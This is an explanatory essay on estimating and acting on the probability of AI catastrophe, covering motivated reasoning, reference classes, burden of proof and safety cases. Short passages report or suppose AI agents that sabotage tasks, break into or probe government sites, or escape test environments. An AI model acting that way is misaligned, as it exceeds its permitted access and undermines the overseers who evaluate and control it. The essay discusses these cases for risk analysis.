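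Researchers could adapt the childcare experiment to AI. They would recruit people who assign the same probability to catastrophe but have opposite hopes about a pause, and show them two conflicting safety evaluations of an AI model. For half of the participants, the researchers would switch which evaluation found the model dangerous. If participants' opinions of the evaluation methods depended on whether the results suited their hopes about a pause, that would be much better evidence of motivated reasoning than what the two sides have said about each other.

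### Why a correlation is not enough

People who support a pause tend to think AI is more dangerous than people who oppose one do. This pattern would appear even if everyone reasoned perfectly, so it does not show that people have adjusted their estimates to suit their politics. Suppose everyone shares Greg's values and his break-even probability of 7.5%, but half think the risk is 2% and half think it is 20%, purely because they have read different evidence. Those who think the risk is 20% will favour a pause, and the others will oppose it. Their beliefs will have determined their policy views, as decision analysis recommends.

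Elections show the same difficulty. Before the 1932 American presidential election, 93% of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters predicted that he would win, and 73% of Herbert Hoover's supporters predicted that Hoover would. Krizan and Windschitl note that in later elections the correlation between how people intended to vote and whom they expected to win ranged from 0.42 to 0.68. Wishful thinking could produce this correlation, but so could a preference for likely winners. What people know about a candidate might also affect both their vote and their prediction.

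A third factor could easily influence both forecasts and policy views in the dispute over AI. Someone who distrusts large technology companies may expect them to build unsafe systems and also want the government to restrain them for other reasons. Following people over time would help, because a forecast that changes before a policy view cannot have been adjusted to fit it. Some doubt would remain, because people who lower their estimates after joining an AI company may have reasoned towards a comfortable conclusion, or they may have learned something about the company's safety work.

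### What analysts can do about it

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt sort biases by how easily an analyst can correct them. Errors of logic, such as ignoring how common something is or trusting a small sample as much as a large one, are usually easy to correct. People generally accept the correction once an analyst explains it. Overconfidence and staying too close to the first number one hears are harder to correct. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt class every motivational bias as hard to correct, and they found only anecdotal evidence on how experts shade their estimates to favour the option they prefer.

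One common precaution is to ask people for probabilities before anyone names the decision. Some evidence on timing supports this. Kunda describes experiments in which people were less biased if they were told, before seeing the evidence, that they would have to justify their judgements. Telling them afterwards made no difference, presumably because they had already interpreted the evidence.

Almost everyone qualified to estimate the risk from AI already knows about the dispute over a pause and can see how each side would use their answer. An analyst might do better to ask questions whose implications are less obvious. For example, a participant who wanted to help one side would not have known which answer to give to the Forecasting Research Institute's question about very fast economic growth.

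Analysts can also get factual judgments from experts and value judgments from policymakers, as Hammond and Adelman did in Denver. This stops a policymaker who wants a pause from supplying the probabilities that justify one. But experts have wishes too, and most people who know a great deal about advanced AI either build it or work on its dangers, so excluding everyone with a stake would exclude most of the knowledge. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt recommend using several experts with different points of view, which shows how much the estimates vary. The experts' biases may not cancel out, however, since everyone on a balanced panel might want to believe that their field matters.

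Another technique is to test an estimate with hypothetical bets, as analysts do at the end of a probability interview. Most experts who say a cost is equally likely to fall above or below some figure strongly prefer to bet on one side, and the analyst can then persuade them to move the figure. Real bets can make estimates worse when other people are watching. Seybert and Bloomfield ran experimental markets in which people bet more heavily on what they wanted to happen. Other traders mistook those bets for a sign of good information and became too optimistic.

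Montibeller and von Winterfeldt say that scoring rules are the only one of these techniques researchers had tested against motivational bias by 2015, with mixed results. One weakness is that scoring rules barely penalize small errors. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes the risk is 2% but reports 0.12% adds only about 0.00035 to their expected score. If each full point costs $100, that is less than four cents. Scoring rules also give no warning, until the results are in, to someone who has sincerely talked themselves into the wrong credence.

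Near-term forecasts can be checked against results, which can expose someone who consistently expects AI to advance more slowly or more quickly than it does. But people can see their results every week and remain biased, as the sports fans do. Krizan and Windschitl also suggest that people restrain their wishes when they expect a forecast to be checked, and few people expect to be held to a forecast about 2100. A person could therefore forecast next year's models without bias and still base their P(doom) on their hopes or fears.

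Since none of these remedies is reliable, an analyst should also work out how large a bias would have to be to change the decision. Greg puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.12% and would favour a pause only above 7.5%. Correcting for wishful thinking would change his choice only if it had lowered his odds of catastrophe by a factor of nearly 70. Someone with the same values who puts the risk at 5% would switch if bias had lowered their odds by a factor of about 1.5, so even a modest bias could change that person's decision.

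## How the choice of reference class sets the starting probability

To estimate the chance of something new, people usually look at how often similar things have happened before. The set of past cases they choose as similar is called a *reference class*. Two forecasters with no hopes or fears about AI could still start with very different probabilities if they choose different reference classes.

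Suppose Anna, who is 82 and has diabetes, is considering a hip replacement. Of her surgeon's last 500 hip replacements, 50 failed (10%). Among the 40 patients over 80, 8 operations failed (20%), and among the 5 of those patients who also had diabetes, 2 failed (40%). Anna's break-even probability of failure is 25%, so she should have the operation if she goes by either of the larger groups and decline if she goes by the smallest. The smallest group resembles her most, but it has only 5 patients. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics, but Anna still has to judge how many patients are enough to make the statistics reliable.

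Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that every interpretation of probability has this problem if it gives any real guidance, though philosophers often treat it as a problem only for people who define probability as a frequency. Someone who defines probability as the physical tendency of a set-up, for example, has to say which features belong to the set-up. Anna also has to choose a class if she wants her credence, or degree of belief, to fit the evidence. She could avoid the choice by treating any consistent credence as equally good, but then hers would give her no good reason to accept or refuse surgery. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) agrees that calling a probability a credence does not solve the problem.

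Hájek thinks part of the difficulty disappears if we treat all probabilities as conditional. The chance of failure given that a patient is over 80 differs from the chance given that she is also diabetic, but the two do not conflict. He concedes that Anna still has to work out which one to rely on.

### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for turning a record into a probability. If something has happened k times in n cases, the chance that it happens in the next case is

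(k + 1)/(n + 2).

The counts in this table are hypothetical. The last column uses another common starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, which changes the formula to (k + ½)/(n + 1).

| Reference class | Cases | Catastrophes | Laplace's rule | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New technologies, counting minor ones | 100 | 0 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Major new technologies only | 20 | 0 | 4.5% | 2.4% |
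| Meetings of a weaker species with a stronger one | 5 | 3 | 57% | 58% |

The odds of catastrophe are about 135 times as high in the last row as in the first. Greg's break-even probability was 7.5%, so with his values he should proceed if he thinks of AI as a technology and pause if he thinks of it as a species. Farah's break-even probability was about four in a million, so she should favour a pause whichever row she uses.

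Laplace's rule assumes that every case has the same unknown chance of ending in catastrophe and that the cases are otherwise independent. It also assumes that, before we see any cases, every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Finally, it assumes that the new case is of the same kind as the earlier ones, and people disagree about whether that is true of AI.

With no cases, the rule gives 50%. Someone who narrows the class to two technologies capable of killing most of humanity, neither of which has done so, gets 25%. The estimate rises from 4.5% to 25% because the class has fewer cases, although nobody has learned anything alarming about AI.

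### The classes people use for AI

The best argument for classing AI with other new technologies is that they are numerous and well documented. Companies build AI to sell it, and engineers have usually made dangerous products safer by learning from accidents. But very few of those technologies could have killed everyone, so their record is weak evidence about one that might. Any living observer will also count zero past extinctions, because nobody would have survived to record one.

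Other people compare AI risk with failed predictions of doom. In 1968, for example, the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. This class is useful because well-informed people do find frightening arguments persuasive, and a forecaster can correct for that without understanding how AI works. However, every past prediction of human extinction must have failed if we are here to count them. People also averted some lesser disasters by heeding the warnings. Chemists warned in 1974 that certain gases would destroy the ozone layer, and governments later restricted those gases. In the notation of the pause formula, that case is evidence that precautions can make p′ low, but it provides little evidence about p.

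People who expect catastrophe often point to cases of more capable species displacing others, as the concerned participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study did. They think this class captures what makes AI different from a steam engine, which is the ability to outthink whatever stands in its way. But the best-known examples all involve humans. We get a single case if we count humanity once, and dozens if we count each kind of large mammal that died out after people arrived, though researchers still dispute how far climate change was responsible. Including species that have thrived around people, such as rats and pigeons, would lower the starting probability. These cases also differ from AI in that no weaker species designed the stronger one to be useful to it.

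The arrival of colonising powers is a useful reference class because both sides could plan, negotiate and deceive. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with a few hundred Spaniards, and the Aztec capital fell within about two years, but he had many thousands of local allies and smallpox had killed a large part of the population. Japan and Siam kept their independence in the nineteenth century, so the starting probability depends on which encounters a forecaster includes. Conquered peoples usually lost power without dying out, so this class is better suited to estimating the chance of an AI takeover than the chance of extinction.

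Industrial revolutions are the closest match for the scale of change many people expect from AI, and they eventually made most people much richer. But there have been only one or two, or perhaps three if we include the start of farming, and people stayed in charge throughout. Working horses did badly once engines could replace them, so we can't use this class to predict how people will fare without already knowing whether they will be more like the factory owners or the horses this time.

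### Davidson's forecast of AI timelines

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, made the most careful attempt to use several reference classes, but he studied when advanced AI would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. He estimated the chance that researchers would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the end of 2036, defining AGI as programs that can do virtually any mental task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

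He first applied Laplace's rule to the 64 years of unsuccessful research since 1956, which gave a 1 in 66 chance of success in the following year and a 20% chance by 2036. He rejected this result because the same rule, applied in 1956, would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. Counting in months instead of years would have raised the 91% to 99%, even though the research was the same.

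Davidson therefore replaced the 50% with a lower first-year chance based on reference classes. In the simplest version of his method, if the first-year chance is 1/N and n years have passed without success, the chance for the next year is 1/(N + n). He used four classes:

| Reference class | First-year chance of success | How informative Davidson found it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build | At least 1 in 3,000; conservative estimate 1 in 300, optimistic 1 in 50 | Most |
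| Technologies that transform work and society | At most 1 in 130 | Somewhat |
| High-impact technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | At most 1 in 100, or 1 in 300 on stricter assumptions | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | Least |

The mathematical conjectures had the best data, but he thought them the least like AGI. He settled on 1 in 300, which gives a 4% chance by 2036. When he also measured research effort by researchers' working years and by computing power, both of which were growing fast, his overall estimate rose to 8%. Other inputs he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

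These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Davidson deliberately left out evidence about how close researchers were to AGI, so that others could use it to update his estimate. Five more years of AI development have produced a lot of such evidence.

### The dispute over the "outside view"

Psychologists who study planning call a forecast from a reference class the *outside view*. It ignores the details of the case and uses the statistics of similar ones. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, complained that people discussing AI now used the phrase for many other things, including extrapolating trends, deferring to experts and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. He argued that the good reputation of reference classes was making the other methods look better than they deserved.

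Kokotajlo also distinguished reference classes from analogies, which people accept with fewer cases and looser similarities. By that standard, the species comparison is an analogy, and putting its five hypothetical cases into Laplace's rule makes it look like statistics. He did not object to analogies, and gave "torn between thinking of AI as a technology vs. as a new intelligent species" as an example of clear wording. He wanted people to stop saying "outside view" and name the method they were using.

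A critical reviewer replied that people misuse the word "truth" too, and that remembering to take the outside view had often improved their own predictions. The reviewer thought it was enough to ask what someone means by "outside view". Kokotajlo called this milder advice very sensible but stood by his own. Another commenter kept using the phrase for arguments from patterns rather than mechanisms, but agreed that it had made one argument, the economist Robin Hanson's comparison of AI with the earlier transitions to farming and industry, seem stronger than it was.

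### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that extinction from AI has no suitable reference class. They accept that no event has a uniquely correct one and call the difference between AI and other cases "a matter of degree, not kind". An insurer's estimate of a driver's risk might vary by 20% with the choice of past data, which is accurate enough for insurance. They reject animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes for AI, because none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

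A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid ending a civilisation, but astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts because the system is purely physical. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable theory of AI.

They do not think forecasters' track records can help either. They imagine one forecaster who always reports the true probability of an event and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. Under the Brier score, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be confident that the first would score better, so a habit of exaggerating tiny risks would never show up in anyone's record. They conclude that governments should not restrict AI development because of such estimates, and should choose policies that do good even if the risk is negligible.

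One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is also hard to know whether restrictions would increase it, as Narayanan and Kapoor claim they probably would. The reader added that policies should also do good if the risk turns out to be high. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who worked at the forecasting website Metaculus, argued that probabilities for unique and rare events can still be useful for policy.

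Part of the objection is Narayanan and Kapoor's suspicion that scoring rules push unsure forecasters towards the top of their range. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%. Under a proper scoring rule, she expects the best score if she reports the average, about 0.5%. She also needs that number to calculate expected utility, so reporting it does not exaggerate the risk, though it may seem too close to the higher figure.

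Their objection matters much more to someone with Greg's values than to someone with Farah's. An estimate that could be wrong by a factor of 100 is nearly useless to Greg if the range includes 7.5%, but it may be good enough for Farah, as long as she has some reason to think a pause would lower the risk.

### Is the choice of class a hidden value judgement?

The choice of reference class can settle the decision. Whether that choice is a disguised value judgement depends on the person's reason for making it.

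Jonas classes AI with stronger species because he believes a large gap in ability causes displacement, whatever the stronger party is made of. Evidence can count against this causal belief. Ecologists could check, for example, whether animals with a larger advantage in intelligence displace others more often.

Karin thinks technologies are the closer match, and her estimate is 4.5%. She uses the species figure of 57% anyway, because underestimating the risk seems worse to her than overestimating it. That choice is based on her values, and it counts the same concern twice. If she shares Greg's utilities, her break-even probability of 7.5% already reflects how much worse a catastrophe would be than a delay. If she thinks it doesn't reflect this enough, she should change her utilities, where other people can see the change. Someone who reports 1% because he fears falling behind China makes the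 same mistake in the other direction.

Leo classes AI with technologies because he sees it as a tool, as do the experts in one of the two clusters that Severin Field found. His choice is also a belief, but it is harder to test than Jonas's because it affects how he interprets the evidence. He might regard the July break-in by OpenAI's agents as a fault in a badly secured product, while someone who sees AI as an agent would regard it as an escape. The Forecasting Research Institute found that views like his are often part of a wider worldview. A wish may have influenced Leo too, but he would want to correct his estimate if he noticed, whereas Karin knows what she is doing and would not.

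An analyst can distinguish Karin from Jonas and Leo by asking a question with lower stakes, such as whether AI programs would come to dominate an online game that nobody much cares about. Jonas and Leo would have no reason to change their reference classes, but Karin would go back to using technologies as hers.

### Weighting several classes

A forecaster who can't choose between classes can use all of them. Davidson recommends listing several, getting a figure from each and weighting the figures by relevance. With equal weights, the three Laplace estimates of 1%, 4.5% and 57% average 21%. Taking the geometric mean of their odds instead, as Rosenberg and colleagues did with pairs of credences, gives 8%. The largest figure dominates the ordinary average. Greg would favour a pause if he gave the species class a weight of more than about 9% and split the rest evenly between the other two.

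Evidence can sometimes correct the weights given to different reference classes. Suppose someone in 1956 gave equal weight to Laplace's 50% first-year chance of AGI and Davidson's 1 in 300. The chance of 64 years without AGI is about 1.5% on Laplace's assumption and 82% on Davidson's, so by 2020 that person should have put 98% of the weight on Davidson's. Humanity's survival so far can't correct the weights in forecasts of AI catastrophe, because every reference class is consistent with humanity surviving systems too weak to destroy it.

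*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* shows that statistical methods can reduce the problem when someone makes many predictions at once. These methods suit an insurer with thousands of drivers, but they cannot identify the right class for a single case.

Forecasters can also commit to a reference class and to rules for counting cases before they calculate anything, which stops them from trying classes until they like the answer. But anyone who follows the dispute already knows that the class of technologies gives a low probability and the class of displaced species a high one, so forecasters can still choose a class for its answer. One remedy is for a historian to list the cases by a written rule and for someone else to record how each ended, although whoever writes the rule still has to decide whether to include species such as rats and pigeons, which have thrived alongside humans.

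A strict commitment can also prevent a forecaster from correcting a bad assumption. Davidson openly adjusted some of his inputs when they led to results he found unreasonable, and he abandoned Laplace's 50% for that reason. An absurd result is often good evidence of a bad assumption, but a result can also look absurd because it is unwelcome. A forecaster who changes the reference class after seeing the result can at least publish both figures and explain the change.

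## Burden of proof and the choice of default hypothesis

A forecaster who has chosen a reference class and calculated a probability still has to decide whether it is high enough to act on. Suppose a food company hears that a batch of its jars may contain broken glass. If the jars are fine, a recall would waste $1 million. If they do contain glass, leaving them on sale would do $99 million more harm than recalling them. Let p be the company's credence that there is glass, A the cost of acting if the hypothesis is false, and B the cost of not acting if it is true. A recall has an expected cost of (1 − p)A, and leaving the jars on sale has an expected cost of pB. The company should recall them when

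p > A/(A + B).

With A = 1 and B = 99, the threshold is 1%. A manager who says there is almost certainly no glass may well be right, but if the chance of glass is 2%, the company should recall the jars anyway.

This threshold is the break-even probability, written in terms of the two possible mistakes. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, jurors should convict only when their credence in guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. In most civil cases the two mistakes are about equally bad, so the threshold is just over 50%.

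Greg's break-even probability of 7.5% comes from the same formula. If AI would have turned out well anyway, a pause makes the outcome 0.02 worse for him. If AI would have caused a catastrophe, he thinks a pause has a one in four chance of preventing it, which is worth 0.245 to him after accounting for the delay. The threshold is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.245). If he gave the pause only a one in ten chance of preventing a catastrophe, the threshold would rise to 17% with the same values. A burden of proof therefore depends on both values and beliefs about how well the remedy works.

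In arguments about AI, people usually pick a *default hypothesis*, a claim that stands until someone brings enough evidence against it, and ask their opponents to refute it instead of stating a threshold. This is misleading when they present the default as a finding. "There is no evidence of danger" may mean that researchers looked hard and found nothing, or that nobody has looked. Suppose Greg's credence that a new model is dangerous is 10%, and the model passes a test that never flags a safe model. If the test catches 80% of dangerous models, his credence should fall to 2.2%, which is below his threshold. If it catches only 10% of them, his credence should fall only to 9.1%, which is still above his threshold.

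"Doom is the default" has two meanings. It can be a forecast that AI will destroy humanity unless developers do something they are not yet doing, and evidence can count for or against that forecast. It can also be a demand that everyone assume catastrophe until somebody proves otherwise, as when someone estimates the risk by starting from catastrophe and then considering how humanity might survive. Arguing for the forecast does not by itself justify the demand.

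Giving survival and catastrophe 50% each still sets a default, because it depends on dividing the future into those two outcomes, and ignorance alone doesn't justify that division over others. Someone who instead treats every number of survivors from zero to eight billion as equally likely would put the chance of extinction at about one in eight billion.

### Do scientists need values to accept a hypothesis?

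Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists can leave it to other people to decide how much evidence is enough. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that they cannot. No scientific hypothesis is ever completely verified, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. People should want more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously framed the question that way.

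The chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis later became known as *inductive risk*, a term from the philosopher Carl Hempel. Hempel held that values can affect how much evidence a scientist requires but are not themselves evidence. For example, a drug is no more likely to contain poison because the consequences would be horrible.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require value judgements, and concluded that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses instead of accepting or rejecting them. He imagined tests showing that a batch of polio vaccine is probably, but not certainly, free of active virus. The probability might be high enough for vaccinating pet monkeys but too low for vaccinating children, and the hypothesis does not specify who will get the vaccine. A scientific law is relevant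 to a great many decisions, and the harm from an error differs between them, so no single probability threshold for accepting the law could suit them all.

His argument applies well to AI. The table uses illustrative costs, as a share of the value of a good outcome.

| Policy | Cost if AI is safe anyway | Share of catastrophes it prevents | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests before release | 0.1% | 1 in 10 | 1% |
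| Pause of two and a half years | 2% | 1 in 4 | 7.5% |
| Permanent ban | 50% | All | 50% |

Someone with these values who puts the risk at 5% should support the tests and oppose both the pause and the ban. Asking whether anyone has "proved that AI is dangerous" treats the three policies as if they needed the same proof.

Rudner anticipated the suggestion that scientists should only report probabilities. He replied that a scientist who states that the probability is p has accepted the hypothesis that it is p, and so has still made a value judgement. This inference seems unjustified, because a forecaster can have a credence of 30% in rain without first accepting a hypothesis about that credence. But publishing a number has consequences, so she still has to make value judgements about when to stop investigating and how precisely to report.

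In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Katie Steele agrees that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. She appeals partly to the difference between private and public decisions. For example, an adviser to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has to translate credences into standard phrases such as "very unlikely", which means a probability of at most 10%. An adviser who wavers between 8% and 12% may reasonably consider which wording would do more harm if wrong.

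In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) found inductive risk much earlier in the process, in the choice of methods and in how data are described and interpreted. Her examples come from studies of whether dioxins cause cancer in laboratory animals. A stricter standard of statistical significance produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects. Only a better experiment, such as one with more animals, can reduce both kinds of error. Policymakers who see only the results cannot apply their own values to choices that the scientists have already made.

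Suppose an evaluator reads 1,000 records of an AI agent at work. The agent clearly sabotages its task in 10 of them, and another 40 are ambiguous. The evaluator could report a sabotage rate of 1% or 5%. A forecaster who hears only one of these figures will base a probability on it without knowing that it depends on a judgement about errors. If the evaluator reports 5% to be safe, and an official then applies a low threshold to be safe, they count the same concern twice, as Karin did. The evaluator can avoid this by publishing both counts, although real studies involve too many choices to publish them all this way.

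Winsberg (2024), in *Managing Values in Science*, thinks the difficulty is much deeper. He argues that the values in science are the utilities of decision theory, so scientists would have to know how much worse one outcome is than another, as well as which outcomes they dislike. He imagines a pedestrian asking an expert whether she can cross before a truck arrives. A yes or no answer depends on the expert's beliefs about the truck and on how the expert weighs the pedestrian's life against her reaching the other side. Winsberg thinks these beliefs and values are distinct, but that neither the expert nor an observer can fully separate them in practice.

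Winsberg's main case is a model of minimum alcohol prices in South Africa. Its builders divided drinkers into fifths by wealth, but dividing them into tenths would have shown whether the policy moved money from the poorest tenth to the next poorest. Whether modellers want to know this depends on how they weigh such a transfer against the lives the policy might save. Because a model contains many such choices, Winsberg concludes that scientists cannot give a list of the values behind their results. He also disputes the usual reading of Jeffrey, arguing that Jeffrey never claimed that reporting probabilities would make scientists free of values.

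If Winsberg is right, a belief swap always carries over some of the other person's values. How much this matters depends on the decision. If the expert's values raised a credence from 2% to 3%, the change would not affect the pedestrian's decision if she would refuse to cross at one in a million, but it would if her threshold were 2.5%. Winsberg's argument is therefore a good reason to distrust a calculation whose result is close to the threshold, but a weaker reason to give up calculating.

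### Conservative predictions and conservative decisions

Which forecast is cautious depends on the decision it is used for. Rob Bensinger, who writes about the dangers of AI, separates conservative predictions from conservative decisions, with an example that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2001. A cautious accountant for a toll bridge allows for too little traffic by assuming that half as many drivers as expected will use it, while a cautious engineer allows for too much by assuming ten times as many, most of them in heavy trucks. Assuming that AI will have only modest effects, which people often consider cautious, is like using the accountant's figure to design the bridge.

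Bensinger suspects that many machine-learning researchers assume by default that everything will go well, and would change course only if given overwhelming evidence. He points to a 2022 survey in which 48% of researchers put the probability of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more. He found it hard to reconcile that figure with how calmly the field carried on. Bensinger himself thinks disaster is very likely. His argument does not rely on multiplying a tiny probability by enormous stakes, and he thinks extinction from AI would not deserve major attention if it were very unlikely.

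A critic replied that Bensinger was taking the survey too literally. The critic argued that many researchers give little weight to abstract arguments without direct evidence, and will write down a number when asked even if they have no stable credence in extinction. The response rate was also only about 17%. If the critic is right, the survey did not measure these researchers' beliefs, so it does not show that they made a poor decision given those beliefs. An analyst could test this by asking them for the probability again in different words, or by offering them hypothetical bets, as is done at the end of a probability interview.

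Bensinger's distinction does not settle which decision is conservative, either. An official whose greatest fear is a Chinese lead may consider a pause reckless. Calling a policy "cautious" therefore makes sense only if we specify which mistake it guards against.

### How much evidence does a wild claim need?

The other thing people mean by a burden of proof is a low starting probability. The two meanings fit into one formula. Let the strength of some evidence be the number of times more probable it is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Someone who starts with a credence of p₀ should act once the strength of the evidence exceeds

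(A/B) × (1 − p₀)/p₀.

How strong the evidence must be to justify acting on a hypothesis depends on the hypothesis's starting probability and on how bad it would be to act needlessly or fail to act. If the starting probability is 1 in 1,000 and the two mistakes are equally bad, the evidence has to be 999 times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. If failing to act would be 99 times as bad as acting needlessly, the evidence has to be only about 10 times as probable.

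*Forecasting transformative AI* (Karnofsky, 2021) addresses the second factor. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, thought there was about a two in three chance that AI would bring a qualitatively different future by 2100. He knew that many people's first reaction was that such a claim is too wild to accept without extremely good arguments. He suggested that this reaction usually rests on some simple way of looking at the matter that makes the claim very unlikely, as when someone doubts that a start-up will become the next Google because most start-ups don't. He then looked for views of this kind that might apply to AI.

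One argument for a low starting probability is that only one century can be the most important in history, and if humanity's future is about as long as its past, there are between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries. Karnofsky replied that ours is already unusual, since the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier ones combined. He settled on a starting probability of about 1 in 1,000, and admitted that his own estimate of 15% to 30% was still more than a hundred times as high. By Bayes' rule, reaching 15% would take evidence about 180 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. A ratio of about 10 would be enough to justify an action worth taking at a probability of 1%, such as paying some people to study the question.

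The remaining objections seemed weaker to Karnofsky. Davidson's estimate from minimal information gave a 20% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2100, not much lower than Karnofsky's figure. The economy has grown steadily for two centuries, which made him sceptical of very early dates, but over the longer run growth has accelerated, and one projection of that trend gives explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. He also thought people exaggerate how often experts have wrongly predicted human-level AI, at least since the early 1970s. He concluded that forecasts of transformative AI do not face an enormous burden of proof. He disclosed that three of the four sets of reports he relied on came from his own organisation.

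Karnofsky summed up the argument in an email that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022). He describes several of these angles as mainly a rebuttal of "a giant burden of proof", and adds that specific arguments for transformative AI arriving after 2100 are close to nonexistent. A shortage of arguments for a late date is not evidence for an early one, but Karnofsky did have other evidence, including expert surveys and estimates of the computing power needed. Someone who accepts his whole case about timing can still start from a low probability that the technology will be dangerous.

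### Certainty for, certainty against and ignorance

A single probability also conceals how much evidence lies behind it. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes that experts report three numbers that add up to 1: their certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), their certainty that it will not (N), and their ignorance (I). Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains this with a die. You have seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. You can be 1/6 certain of rolling a star and 2/6 certain of not rolling one, and the other 3/6 is ignorance. Lohn calculates the probability as

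C/(C + N),

which is 1/3 for the die. He also defines the *plausibility* of an outcome as whatever the evidence against it leaves over, or 1 − N, which is 4/6 for the star.

| Certain of catastrophe | Certain of no catastrophe | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 25% | 99.7% |

The expert in the first row claims to know everything relevant, while the expert in the second claims to know almost nothing. The second could truthfully tell one journalist that there is hardly any evidence of danger and another that there is hardly any evidence of safety. Lohn points out that the sceptical and concerned groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's study might have had the same certainty of catastrophe and differed only over the evidence against it. Nobody asked them about this, so he can show only that it is mathematically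 possible.

The three numbers are useful for deciding what to do next. Suppose safety research raises the second expert's certainty of no catastrophe from 0.003 to 0.013. The probability of catastrophe then falls from 25% to about 7%, just below Greg's threshold. When ignorance is this large, even a modest study might change the decision, so it is worth funding one before making a permanent choice.

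Reporting certainty and plausibility separately does not remove the need for a default hypothesis. For the second expert, an official who acts only on the certainty of catastrophe would use 0.1% and let development proceed, while one who acts on plausibility would use 99.7% and stop it. Choosing between these numbers assigns the burden of proof. Even Lohn's 25% assumes that the unknown evidence will resemble the known evidence. Someone who divides the unknown evidence equally between catastrophe and safety would get 50%.

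Lohn also acknowledges that when analysts combine several experts' judgments, the result can depend heavily on the rule they use. If one expert assigns 15% to catastrophe and 85% to safety, and another assigns 20% and 80%, one standard rule gives catastrophe a plausibility of 4% and another gives it 32%. He still recommends that, after the usual question about probability, analysts ask every expert how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against it.

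### Rules that assign the burden

Legislators often write a default into law. In the United States, a company must show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, while the government must show that a dietary supplement is unsafe before taking it off the market. The seller of an untested herb therefore faces a very different burden depending on whether the herb counts as a drug or a supplement.

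The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence would treat superintelligence like a new drug, prohibited until shown to be safe. It does not specify how small the risk must be to count as safe. It also requires a scientific consensus before the ban is lifted, which may be very hard to reach, given that eight weeks of argument barely changed the views of the Forecasting Research Institute's participants. If experts never agree, the prohibition becomes permanent by default, which supporters with Farah's values should count as a disadvantage.

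A *safety case* also puts the burden of proof on the developer, but for one system at a time. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began to require one from every offshore oil platform after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. An AI developer might argue that a model lacks the skills to escape its test environment, or that the safeguards would hold if it tried. A bare assurance is much harder for a reviewer to challenge than a particular step in such an argument.

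OpenAI accepted a burden of this kind in September 2026. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the company said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place. But OpenAI decides for itself when it is confident enough. A developer that both makes the case and judges it can lower the threshold without anyone noticing, which is one reason to want outside evaluators.

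Anthropic shifted part of its burden of proof in February 2026. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, so the default was to stop. Under the revised policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026).

A change of belief could justify this revision without any change of values. If rivals carry on, one company's pause prevents fewer catastrophes, so B is smaller and the threshold is higher. Greg's threshold, for example, would rise from 7.5% to 67% if he thought the pause would prevent only one catastrophe in a hundred. But every company in a close race can make the same calculation, and if they all do, none has to show that its safeguards are adequate. Each company also judges the size of its own lead and has a reason to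 judge it small.

### Who should bear the burden?

One argument for putting the burden of proof on developers is that a catastrophe cannot be undone, while a delay usually can be ended. On most people's values, this makes B much larger than A. Developers also have the best access to the evidence, since they can examine unreleased models and outsiders mostly cannot. If they must prove safety to get permission, they have a reason to run revealing tests, which would mainly supply evidence to their critics if the critics had to prove danger. Developers are also imposing a risk on people who have not agreed to it, which Howard thought nobody had a right to do.

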